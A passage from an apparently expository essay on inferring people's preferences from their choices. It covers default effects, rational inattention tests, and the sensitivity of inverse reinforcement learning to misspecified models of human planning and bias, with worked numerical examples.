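De Lara and Dean (2025), in *Rational Choice Overload*, created a situation in which the default had no special appeal. Participants chose between a default worth 6 points and other options whose values they had to work out from sums written in words. They uncovered these options one at a time, in a fixed order, and each point was worth 50 cents. When at least one option was better than the default, the 307 people in the main experiment still kept the default this often:

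| Alternatives to the default | Kept the default although a better option was available |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 15 | 41% |
| 20 | 44% |

Compared with a single alternative, longer lists raised the share of people who kept the default by 32 percentage points, but the share who never started searching by only 4. Most of the additional people who kept the default had therefore started to search and given up. An observer who assumed that people compare every option would wrongly conclude that the default becomes more attractive as the list gets longer. People were more likely to keep the default if the first better option came late in the list. They also tended to stop sooner after seeing several poor options, apparently because they concluded that the whole list was poor. De Lara and Dean expect both effects to be at least as strong when employees choose a retirement plan, because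 each plan takes effort to understand and employees seldom know how their employer selected the plans.

Real defaults can also appeal to people in their own right. *Limited Attention and Status Quo Bias* (Dean, Kıbrıs and Masatlioglu, 2016) models an existing option as both drawing people's attention and changing their preferences. The effect on attention can explain why people stick with what they have more often when there are many alternatives. The effect on preferences can explain why the existing option sometimes changes how people choose among the others. Neither effect alone could explain people's choices in the paper's laboratory experiments. An observer therefore can't assume that people stick with a default only because comparing options takes effort.

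### Changing the difficulty while outcomes stay the same

To separate effort from taste, researchers can make a choice easier or harder without changing what people can get. Suppose an employee would never move their savings without comparing the funds, and would do so only for a payment of at least $600. If c is the cost of the effort, and d is how much more they value the default than the fund they expect to find, then

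c + d = 600

The same $600 could be all effort, all liking for the default, or any mixture. Now the employer hands out a table that halves the work of comparing the same 40 funds, and the employee is willing to switch for $350:

c/2 + d = 350

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c/2 = 250, so avoiding the effort is worth $500 to the employee and the default itself is worth $100. If we didn't know how much work the table saved, we could still say that avoiding the effort is worth at least $250.

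In *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment of this kind with 2,135 people, who made 12,297 choices. Each person chose from up to five lotteries and a default, which paid 12 tokens for certain. Everyone saw the same options at three levels of difficulty, with each prize written as a long sum, a shorter sum or a single number. If people compared all the options, they should have chosen the default equally often at every level, but they chose it more often when the sums were longer.

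Aguiar and colleagues then tried to recover people's tastes under two assumptions. The first, known as random utility, is that people compare every option and differ only in their tastes. It fitted the hardest and easiest choices separately, but no single distribution of tastes fitted all three levels of difficulty (p < 0.002). An observer who relied on this assumption would conclude that long sums change how people feel about risk. The second assumption is that people consider only some of the options, and that difficulty affects which ones. Under this assumption, the data were consistent with the same tastes at every level (p = 0.66). The researchers estimate that up to 24% of people chose badly at the hardest level because they overlooked options, compared with 17% at the middle level and 4% at the easiest.

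The two models mainly disagree about people who choose the default. Under random utility, these people like the default best, while the model of limited attention ranks it last for everyone and assumes that they considered nothing else. Ranking the default last is a strong assumption, since a very cautious person would prefer 12 certain tokens to all but one of the lotteries, though Aguiar and colleagues report evidence that their participants weren't that cautious. A high p-value shows only that the data don't contradict stable tastes. Still, an observer with data from only the hardest or only the easiest level would have had no reason to doubt that people compare all the options.

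### Testing whether attention costs explain mistakes

Economists have also developed tests of whether people divide their attention well. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) test whether people's apparent mistakes are irrational or a sensible way to save effort. Their test covers every pattern of mistakes that people could make if attention took effort and they used it optimally. It also shows how much people's choices reveal about that effort.

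Suppose participants see a screen full of dots and earn money for saying whether most of them are red or blue, which are equally likely. No cost of attention can explain someone who is right only 25% of the time, because they could reach 75% by reversing all their answers, with no additional effort. Nor can it explain someone who is right 90% of the time when a correct answer pays $1 but 60% of the time when it pays $10. If this person gave each task the attention they now give the other, the total effort would stay the same, and their expected earnings from one task of each kind would rise from

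0.9 × $1 + 0.6 × $10 = $6.90 to

0.6 × $1 + 0.9 × $10 = $9.60.

Both conclusions assume that the person wants the money. For someone who wanted to be wrong, being right only 25% of the time would be a good result. As Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) explain in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, Caplin and Dean's test starts from a known utility function and checks whether people's attention makes sense. Classical tests in economics instead start from a known budget and check whether people maximize some utility function. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy prove that the test of attention is mathematically a special case of the classical kind.

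*Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2022) considers the reverse case, in which a researcher knows exactly what attention costs but not what people want. It proves that for a single set of options, this knowledge gives the researcher essentially no testable predictions, because almost any pattern of choices is either optimal for some utility function or arbitrarily close to a pattern that is.

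The task with the dots shows why. Let v be how much more the person values a right answer than a wrong one, and k the price of a unit of attention. Under the standard measure of attention costs, which is based on information theory, the best the person can do is to be right with probability

exp(v/k) / (1 + exp(v/k))

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/k. Any accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% fits some value of v, and an accuracy below 50% fits someone who prefers to be wrong. If the person is right 75% of the time, v is about 1.1 times k. An observer who thinks attention costs $1 per unit concludes that a right answer is worth about $1.10 to the person, and an observer who thinks it costs $2 concludes that a right answer is worth about $2.20. Both conclusions are consistent with the data.

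Lipnowski and Ravid also show how an observer can detect that they have assumed the wrong cost function. For a broad class of cost functions, a person's choices from the full set of options often determine what they will choose when some options are removed. If the observer has assumed the wrong function, these predictions can fail. In the pension example, an employer could remove half the funds from the list and check whether employees respond as the assumed cost function implies.

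Removing options can reveal what people notice, even without assuming how much effort thinking takes. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how to infer both preferences and attention from choices alone. The method assumes that removing an option someone hasn't noticed doesn't affect which others they notice. Suppose an employee picks the default from a list that also contains funds A and B, but picks B when A is removed. If the employee hadn't noticed A, removing it would not have changed their choice, so they must have noticed A and preferred the default to it.

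All these methods assume that people's tastes stay the same when the difficulty or the list changes. The data can't prove this, because a version of the greedy explanation still fits them. Perhaps some people prefer a guaranteed amount when the arithmetic is long and a lottery when it is short. That is hard to believe, but the assumption can fail in other settings. For example, an employee may take a confusing description of a fund as a sign of hidden fees, so a clearer description would change their opinion of the fund as well as the effort of reading about it.

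Aguiar and colleagues warn that outside experiments, the options people face may be related to their tastes, which is a further problem for a system that only observes people. Cautious people might prefer employers who offer a short, simple list of funds. Comparing choices from short and long lists would then mix the effect of their caution with the effect of an easier choice. An employer could avoid this by giving the comparison table to a randomly chosen half of the staff.

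## How errors in the assumed planner carry over to inferred preferences

An observer has to assume some planner, and any planner a researcher can write down will differ somewhat from the real one. The argument's fourth premise, that models with computational limits make inferred preferences more accurate, therefore depends on how errors in the planner affect the inferred preferences. Every advance in psychology improves value learning if small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the preferences, but if a small error can reverse the preferences, a better model doesn't guarantee more accurate preferences unless it is perfect.

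### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the observer's task as solving an equation. A person with reward function R\* and planner g produces the policy g(R\*). The observer assumes a planner f and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward function R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R\*)

The assumed planner is robust to the error if every such R′ is equivalent to R\*, whatever the person wants. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R′ and R\* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy isn't available.

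Suppose a customer values three pizzas at 2, 1 and 0, and orders them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 correctly infers which pizza is best, but also infers that the middle pizza is only 0.1 worse than the best and 2.2 better than the worst. A system that acted on these inferred values would serve the middle pizza rather than take a 90% chance of the best one and a 10% chance of the worst, even though the gamble is worth 1.8 to the customer and the middle pizza is worth 1.

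The paper covers the two standard planners and a third, maximum causal entropy, in which a person maximizes reward plus a bonus for choosing randomly, weighted by α. Such a person prefers to have more options. If one restaurant has a single dish with a reward of 3 and another has ten dishes with a reward of 1 each, they choose the second 57% of the time at α = 1, while a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses it only 12% of the time.

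| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only those equivalent to a change in rewards that keeps the same optimal policies | Only a wrong α |

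A wrong β is harmless because doubling β has the same effect on behavior as doubling every reward. For any error outside the table, the observer would get at least one reward function wrong, though not necessarily most of them.

The table also assumes that the observer knows how much the person discounts the future and what they believe their actions will lead to. If the observer is wrong about either, the inferred preferences may not give even the right optimal policies under any of the three planners. Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct result, although in their previous paper, from 2023, they had expected that it "presumably" would.

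### Measuring the distance between reward functions

To say how wrong an inferred reward function is, we need a measure of distance. The obvious choice is to subtract one set of numbers from the other, but this can be misleading. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a measure called the STARC distance. It first removes differences that can't affect any choice, then rescales both reward functions to the same size, and finally takes half the distance between them. For a single choice among three pizzas, the first step just subtracts the average value. If the true values are 3, 2 and 1, the two measures compare like this:

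| Inferred values | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 20, 10 | 33.7 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.8 | 1 |

The ordinary distance is largest for the harmless inference. A STARC distance of 0 means that two reward functions rank policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an observer whose inferred rewards are that far from the true ones has learned very little. A small STARC distance guarantees that a machine acting on the inferred rewards loses only a small share of the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies.

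By this measure, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality stays within a distance ε of the truth if and only if the person acts like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within ε of their own. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same results, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate that ε = 0.1 allows a change in rewards of about 20% of the size of the reward function. The earlier paper gave half that figure because its proof left out a factor of two.

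### A slightly wrong discount rate

Suppose someone is deciding whether to take a course that requires effort this year and pays off next year. The effort is worth −8 to them and the payoff 10, and they count next year's rewards at 90% of their value. Taking the course is therefore worth −8 + 0.90 × 10 = 1. An observer correctly infers from their choices that the course is worth 1, but assumes that they count next year at 91%. Many pairs of rewards fit, including these:

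| Inferred effort | Inferred payoff | Value of the course at 91% | Value at the person's real 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −909 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

The first row is nearly right. According to the second row, the person would be better off without the course. The observer's data fit both rows equally well.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen in every environment where actions make any difference. The observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5, however close the assumed discount rate is to the real one. The result applies to all three standard planners and to almost any other that discounts by a fixed percentage per period.

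The large error comes from huge rewards that almost cancel out. In the example, the value of the course is wrong by 0.01 times the inferred payoff. If the observer knew that no reward was larger than 20, the value would be wrong by at most 0.2, and the observer would still conclude that the course is worthwhile. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results. They add that this is not straightforward, since the restriction must not exclude what the person really wants.

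### Wrong beliefs about the world

An observer can also misjudge what a person believes. Imagine someone crossing an icy square, where a step to the right takes them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. Here are two reward functions they might have:

| Actual movement | Reward function A | Reward function B |
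|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On ice, trying to go right has an average reward of 1 under both reward functions: (1 + 1 + 1)/3 under A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 under B. The averages for the other three directions also match, so people with these two reward functions behave identically on ice. On firm ground, however, A favors going right and B favors going left. An observer who thinks the ice is firm ground will therefore infer the same preferences for both people and must be badly wrong about at least one of them.

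This example comes from Skalse and Abate, apart from the exact numbers. They prove that any mismatch in beliefs, however small, has this effect. Reward function B is strange, because it makes a person enjoy slipping. As with the course, an observer who could rule out strange rewards would be safer than the theorem suggests.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

The theorem about discount rates covers people who discount by a fixed percentage per period. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) allows any pattern of weights on future rewards. One such pattern is bounded planning, in which a person gives full weight to rewards in the next n steps and ignores later ones. Another is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t) or a similar formula.

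With hyperbolic weights, a person's preferences can change over time. Suppose joining a gym is worth −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits of exercise 30, and that these occur one step apart. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. Someone who always follows their original plan joins and exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee the change joins and then goes home. Someone who does foresee it never joins. All three have the same rewards, so an observer who assumed the wrong planner would infer the wrong preferences from their behavior.

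The paper's main theorem is that even an observer who knows exactly how a person weights the future generally can't tell from their behavior what would be best under different weights. Suppose someone looks two years ahead and chooses a job for its early salary. What the job would bring in year five didn't influence the choice, so the choice is no evidence of how much they would value it. A system that plans five years ahead for them would have to learn this from something else, such as a decision they make in year four.

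This is a serious problem for the argument from computational limits, because a correct model of a short-sighted planner keeps the system from misreading the person but doesn't supply the preferences it needs to plan further ahead than the person does. Skalse and Abate prove only that, for any two different patterns of weights, the problem arises in some environment. They extend this to nearly all environments when the patterns differ in how much weight they give to the next step. They leave open what happens when an observer assumes the wrong pattern.

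### Which errors a limited planner would cause

None of these theorems mentions limited computation, but we can use them to sort its effects. The table assumes that the observer believes in Boltzmann rationality:

| Limit on the person's thinking | What the observer gets wrong | What can go wrong in the inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, equally likely for equal stakes | β | Nothing |
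| More random slips on harder problems | β differs between situations | The ranking, but not the best policy |
| A shortcut that usually misses the best option in some situations | The direction of mistakes | Even the best policy |
| A short planning horizon | The weight on future rewards | Even the best policy |
| A simplified picture of the world | The person's beliefs | Even the best policy |

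The customer who added one topping at a time and stopped at olives belongs in the third row, and the chess player who searched two moves deep belongs in the fourth. Limited planning can therefore cause every kind of error that the standard models do not tolerate. Boltzmann rationality is a safe assumption only for people who make mistakes at random and choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

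### A planner that is almost right

Even if an assumed planner predicts behavior almost perfectly, the preferences inferred with it can be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate show that this is possible for any planner in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behavior. Suppose one person values tea 0.001 more than coffee and another values it 0.001 less. With β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. A tiny error in the assumed planner is enough to make an observer mistake one person's preferences for the other's, although they are opposite and so have a STARC distance of 1.

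People who care this little are unusual, but to exclude them the observer would need to know that the differences between options are large. Requiring large rewards isn't enough, because someone could value both drinks at about 1,000 and still prefer tea by only 0.001.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative theorem of a different kind. They measure the difference between two planners by the KL divergence, which is the average amount by which the log-probability of a person's actions under the real planner exceeds that under the assumed one. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, they construct a real planner that is as close as we like to the assumed one, in every situation and for every reward. Yet the observer's estimate ends up at least half the largest possible distance from the truth.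 (The theorem states this for squared distance, but the proof supports only a quarter there. If the true value lies between 0 and 1 and the estimate is 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25.)

Their example works like a dial that a person can turn to any point between 0 and 1. A number θ describes the person's taste, from 0 for low settings to 1 for high ones. The observer sees the person turn the dial all the way up and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 greatly overrate a tiny range of settings at the very top. If the range is narrow enough, they hardly ever choose a setting within it, so their planner is almost identical to the assumed one. Even so, a θ near 0 is the most likely explanation when someone turns the dial all the way up.

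Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur at exactly the points the observer happens to see. A larger sample of the same person's choices would be mostly low settings.

### When small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues also prove a positive theorem. Let θ\* be the true reward parameters, θ′ the observer's estimate, and D the divergence between the real and assumed planners, averaged over the situations the person gets into. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

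expected value of ‖θ′ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

The condition requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the person's preferences θ, to bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Each action is then most likely in one region of possible tastes and becomes steadily less likely as we move away from it. For example, if raising the value someone places on chocolate has made them less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again.

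With unlimited data, we can derive the bound in three steps:

1. The observer picks the θ′ that makes the behavior most probable under the assumed planner, so θ′ fits at least as well as θ\*.
2. It can't fit better by more than D, because D is how far the assumed planner at θ\* falls short of the real planner, and nothing fits better on average than the real planner.
3. Because of the curvature, moving a distance d away from θ′ worsens the fit by at least (c/2) · d². The distance to θ\* therefore satisfies (c/2) · d² ≤ D.

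The bound is linear in the squared error. To halve the guaranteed distance, researchers have to reduce the divergence to a quarter.

This bound is more useful when c is larger. Consider a single choice between an option worth θ and an option worth 0, with β = 1. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.32. If θ can be anywhere between −5 and 5, c is only 0.007, and the same divergence allows an error of up to 1.7. c is smaller over the wider range because when someone almost always picks the same option, their choices barely show how strongly they prefer it.

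Planning ahead can break the condition. Hong and colleagues give an example on a small grid, retold here as a choice of vacation. A traveler who goes north can visit either a beach worth θ or a mountain worth 10 − θ, and will pick whichever they like more. Going south leads to a town worth 6. Someone with θ = 2 goes north for the mountain, someone with θ = 5 goes south, and someone with θ = 8 goes north for the beach. A trip north therefore fits two opposite tastes. This can happen whenever one action keeps several goals open, which is common in everyday life.

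For two particular errors, the paper also limits D itself. If the person and the assumed planner differ only in their discount factors γ\* and γ′, then

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ′ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ′)(1 − γ\*))

A similar formula applies to wrong beliefs. Both limits shrink to zero as the error does, contrary to what we might expect from the STARC results. But the limits can be far too loose to use. For example, with five actions, rewards of up to 4, and an observer who takes a discount factor of 0.97 to be 0.98, the limit on D is 667.

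### Tests with simulated and real people

Because the bounds are loose, Hong and colleagues ran experiments to measure the errors in practice. They began with three versions of an 8-by-4 grid, where a simulated traveler could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a closer stop worth 1 while avoiding lava worth 0. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, which it chose from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some travelers underestimated the chance of going astray, so they headed past the lava for the distant goal. Others discounted the future too heavily and preferred the closer stop. In both cases, small divergences between the real and assumed planners led to small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally to the divergences.

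The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, choosing among 32 candidates. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. The error again rose and fell with the divergence.

The researchers then recorded 10 people playing a simplified version of the game. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it with a near-optimal pilot to create a series of assumed planners. The error in the inferred position shrank as the imitation's share of the mix grew.

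These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy in two respects. The observer had only one number to infer, so there could not be large rewards that cancel out. And the assumed planners in the human experiment moved directly toward the truth, because they were made by mixing in an imitation of the behavior the observer had to explain. A psychologist improving a model has no such imitation to add, and may replace one mistake with another. In other simulations, inferring preferences with a wrong model of someone's biases did worse than making no inference at all.

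### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Skalse and Abate conclude that inferring preferences from behavior is highly sensitive to errors in the planner, while Hong and colleagues see reason for optimism. Their theorems don't contradict each other. They ask about different things:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues (positive theorem) |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Difference in how the rewards rank policies | Squared difference between reward parameters |
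| Possible rewards | Any, unless restricted | Bounded, with a known form |
| Errors in the planner | The worst one of a given size | Those that satisfy log-concavity |
| What must hold | The guarantee, for every reward function | The bound, on average, for the true reward |
| If several rewards fit equally well | Counts as a possible error | Excluded by assumption |

For the tea drinkers, the size of the error depends heavily on how it is measured. If someone values tea 0.001 more than coffee and the observer infers 0.001 less, the squared error is 0.000004, but the STARC distance is 1, the maximum. Which measure is more informative depends on how the system uses the inferred preference. The person loses only 0.001 if the system chooses one drink, but 1,000 if it repeats the mistake across a million choices.

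Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They chose to measure parameters because nobody knows in advance where a system will use the rewards, and in some environments a small disagreement causes a large loss. Skalse and Abate also object that in most real cases several reward functions fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown that log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that relying on their bound where log-concavity fails could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

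A similar disagreement arose earlier in statistics. Houman Owhadi and colleagues showed in 2015 that two very similar models can lead Bayesian inference to opposite conclusions, and Björn Sprungk showed in 2020 that the inference is stable if we measure the similarity of models differently.

The worst case deserves more weight in value learning than in most engineering, because a powerful system may search for unusual actions that score well on the rewards it has inferred incorrectly. But the worst cases here mostly involve rewards that are enormous, bizarre or close to zero. An observer with reasonable expectations about what people want would consider those rewards unlikely, and could then benefit from a more accurate model of the planner even if that model is imperfect.

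### Guarantees since 2025

The negative results still hold, and recent theorems obtain guarantees by assuming more about the person or the rewards, or by concluding less. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers people whose behavior would make sense under a reward function close to their own, for example because they are slightly mistaken about the task or more random than the learner assumes. The learned rewards carry over to new environments as well as that nearby reward function does, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. This guarantee doesn't cover a chess player who overlooks a forced win, because the move would make sense only under a very different goal.

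*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that misjudges the hidden state because its model of how the world works is inexact. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of this error, so quartering the error halves the bias. The result assumes a limit on the size of the reward parameters, which excludes the huge rewards that produce the worst cases.

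Other researchers try to avoid choosing a planner by hand. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks with known rewards and training a system to infer rewards directly from behavior.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the result most relevant to limited thinkers. Its observer doesn't need to know how people choose, only the most that each person's results can fall short of the best possible. The customer in the earlier example values olives at 3 and the best pizza at 4. If the observer knows that this customer never loses more than 1 by choosing badly, the observer can conclude from the olive order that no other pizza is worth more than 1 above olives. This holds whether the customer followed a rule of thumb, searched badly or made a slip.

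Each additional person's behavior rules out more reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied behavior can narrow the set to rewards under which the truly best policy is at least nearly optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves nearly optimally. They also construct cases in which two common alternatives keep a fixed error that their method avoids. One alternative fits a maximum-entropy model with a different level of randomness for each person, and the other ranks people by how well they do.

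The limit on each person's losses is still an assumption about their thinking, but experiments like the knapsack one can measure these losses without identifying the method people use. The guarantee fails if the assumed limit is too low. An observer who thought the pizza customer never lost more than 0.5 would conclude that the best pizza is worth at most 3.5 and rule out the customer's real tastes.

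## What simulated people with known biases show

The theorems about wrong planners describe how badly an observer's inferences can go wrong, but not how badly they usually do. To measure the usual error, researchers need people whose true reward functions they already know. Chan and colleagues explain that real volunteers could describe what they want, but researchers would have to interpret those descriptions using some theory of human bias, and would never find out if the theory was wrong. Real people also have several biases at once, and researchers can't remove one to see what changes. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people with programs that choose actions using a known reward function and a known bias. They had an observer infer the reward function from the actions, then compared the result with the true one.

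### Changing one part of an equation

The biases are all changes to the Bellman equation, a standard tool for calculating the best action:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) )

V(s) is how much future reward a person can expect from situation s. Each action a can lead to several new situations s′, with probabilities P. For each new situation, the person adds the immediate reward r to that situation's value, discounted slightly by γ. They average these sums for each action, weighted by P, and take the highest average. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, a program starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until they stop changing, with each repetition including rewards one step further ahead.

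Chan and colleagues created eight biases by altering one part at a time:

| Bias | What changes in the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A weighted average that favors better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem even more likely |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely |
| Prospect bias | Large rewards count for less than their full size, and losses can count more than gains |
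| Extremal bias | The best moment matters more than the total |
| Heavy discounting | γ is too low |
| Short horizon | The calculation stops after h repetitions |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Delay reduces value steeply at first and then more gently |

Each bias has an adjustable strength. For the illusion of control, the simulated person raises every probability to the power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two possible outcomes and n = 2, they treat an 80% chance as 94%.

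The main tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions. Three of the situations each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer was given the environment and 3, 15 or 30 steps of behavior, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate.

Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward function. An observer that assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates scores 4.16. One that assigns 50% to the true candidate scores 0.69, and one that assigns it 100% scores 0.

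### When a bias reveals more than good judgment

At their most helpful strengths, seven of the eight biases, all except prospect bias, led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. This comparison was made after 30 steps, with an observer who knew both the bias and its strength. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

The bias strengths that helped inference most would be fairly unusual in real people. At the best level of optimism, someone facing a coin toss between two outcomes feels 96% sure of getting the one worth 1 more. The best setting for the illusion of control was its opposite (n = 0.1), at which an 80% chance feels like 53%. The result therefore shows that biased behavior can be more informative, but it doesn't show that typical human biases make behavior more informative.

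Biases can help an observer infer preferences, because a rational person often does the same thing whatever their exact tastes. Suppose a customer can have a pizza with or without olives, and olives add 1, 2 or 3 to its value. A rational customer always orders the olives, so their orders don't reveal which number is right. A Boltzmann-rational customer with β = 1 orders them 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough orders can tell. Chan and colleagues prove that, for any number of candidate preferences, there are tasks where biased behavior reveals which one is right but rational behavior gives no information about it. The observer has to know β, though, because a customer with β = 2 who values olives at 1 also orders them 88% of the time.

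Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for people who are still learning what they like. If a person's choices approach the best possible ones, an observer can learn which option is best but is not guaranteed to learn how much better it is. If the person's choices approach Boltzmann rationality instead, the observer can also learn the sizes of the rewards, provided it knows β and the sum of all the rewards.

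In Chan and colleagues' driving example, a driver wants to keep up speed and merge into the right lane, where two slower cars are traveling. The observer has to work out how much the driver cares about speed, given four equally likely possibilities. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars in all four cases. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if they care little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if they care enough.

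| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (1.386 = nothing learned) | Similarity of inferred to true rewards (1 = same proportions) | Performance of a car using the inferred rewards (1 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces the log losses. For a seven-step driver, all four answers remain possible, so the loss is ln 4 = 1.386. If two of the answers make a three-step driver overtake and the other two make the driver merge, either maneuver leaves two possibilities, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.693. If only the strongest preference for speed makes a five-step driver overtake, the observer learns the exact answer a quarter of the time and is left with three possibilities the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.824.

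The last two columns come from a different inference method, which Chan and colleagues helped by starting its search at the true rewards. It still made poor inferences from the seven-step driver. However, a car that acted on those inferences performed at 86% of the best possible level, so the hidden preference had a limited effect on its performance.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a machine. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests the related idea of getting people to judge behavior the way a system assumes they do. Changing the question people answered raised the share of their judgments that fitted one standard model from 54.8% to 65.2%.

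### Mistaking a bias for noise

The benefits disappear when the observer assumes the wrong planner. Chan and colleagues repeated the inferences with an observer that treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The inferences became far worse, and this effect was much larger than the differences between biases. For some biases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial probabilities.

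The researchers illustrate the problem with a walk across a frozen lake, where a small reward is nearby and a larger one is farther away. Someone who plans no more than four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward and walks to the near one. The observer assumes that the walker considered both, and concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them.

The lake has 25 candidate reward functions, so an observer that learns nothing gives the true one a probability of 4%, which is a log loss of 3.2. Suppose that under the true rewards, walking to the distant reward is better than walking to the near one by 1, even allowing for the danger of falling through a hole. At β = 10, the observer gives a person with these rewards a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of choosing the near reward. If the person does choose it, and that choice had an overall probability of about 50% across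 all the candidates, the observer's probability for the true reward function drops to 0.0004% and its log loss rises to 12.5.

Much of this penalty is for overconfidence. At β = 1, the observer would assign the same "mistake" a probability of 27%, so the walk would be only weak evidence against the truth. An observer that treats bias as noise can reduce the penalty by assuming more noise, but it also learns less. Log loss also doesn't measure how much harm a system would do by acting on its conclusions. A confident mistake about a reward that never affects a decision raises the log loss without harming the person.

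### The right bias at the wrong strength

An observer can improve on Boltzmann rationality with an imperfect model of a person's bias. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer that assumed the right type of bias did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if it had the strength wrong. An observer that mistook a short horizon for heavy discounting, or the reverse, also did significantly better, so approximately the right type could be enough.

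The frozen lake example suggests why. If someone plans four steps ahead and the observer assumes five, the observer may misread why they don't pursue a reward exactly five steps away. If the observer assumes they plan all the way ahead, it can make this mistake about every reward more than four steps away.

This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about slightly wrong discount rates. That theorem depends on enormous rewards, and the list of 64 candidates contains only modest ones. Chan and colleagues also found that an observer needs a precise model of the bias, not just an approximate one, to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

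In these tests the researchers told the observer what the bias was. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an observer could discover a bias from behavior. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time, but a diner remembers half of all bad meals as good. To the diner, the success rate seems to be 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. If they misremember meals at every restaurant in the same way, they choose exactly like an unbiased diner in a town with better restaurants. An observer that sees only where the diners eat can't tell the two apart, and the programs that Biechy and colleagues trained to distinguish them were right 50% of the time. Chan and colleagues' observer had an easier task because it also knew how the environment worked.

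Some biases become detectable if the observer intervenes. People with confirmation bias discount evidence against what they already believe, so they keep choosing an option after it has begun to fail. When Biechy and colleagues made an option fail in simulations, they exposed this bias within 16 to 27 rounds. They warn that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

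### Options that never came to mind

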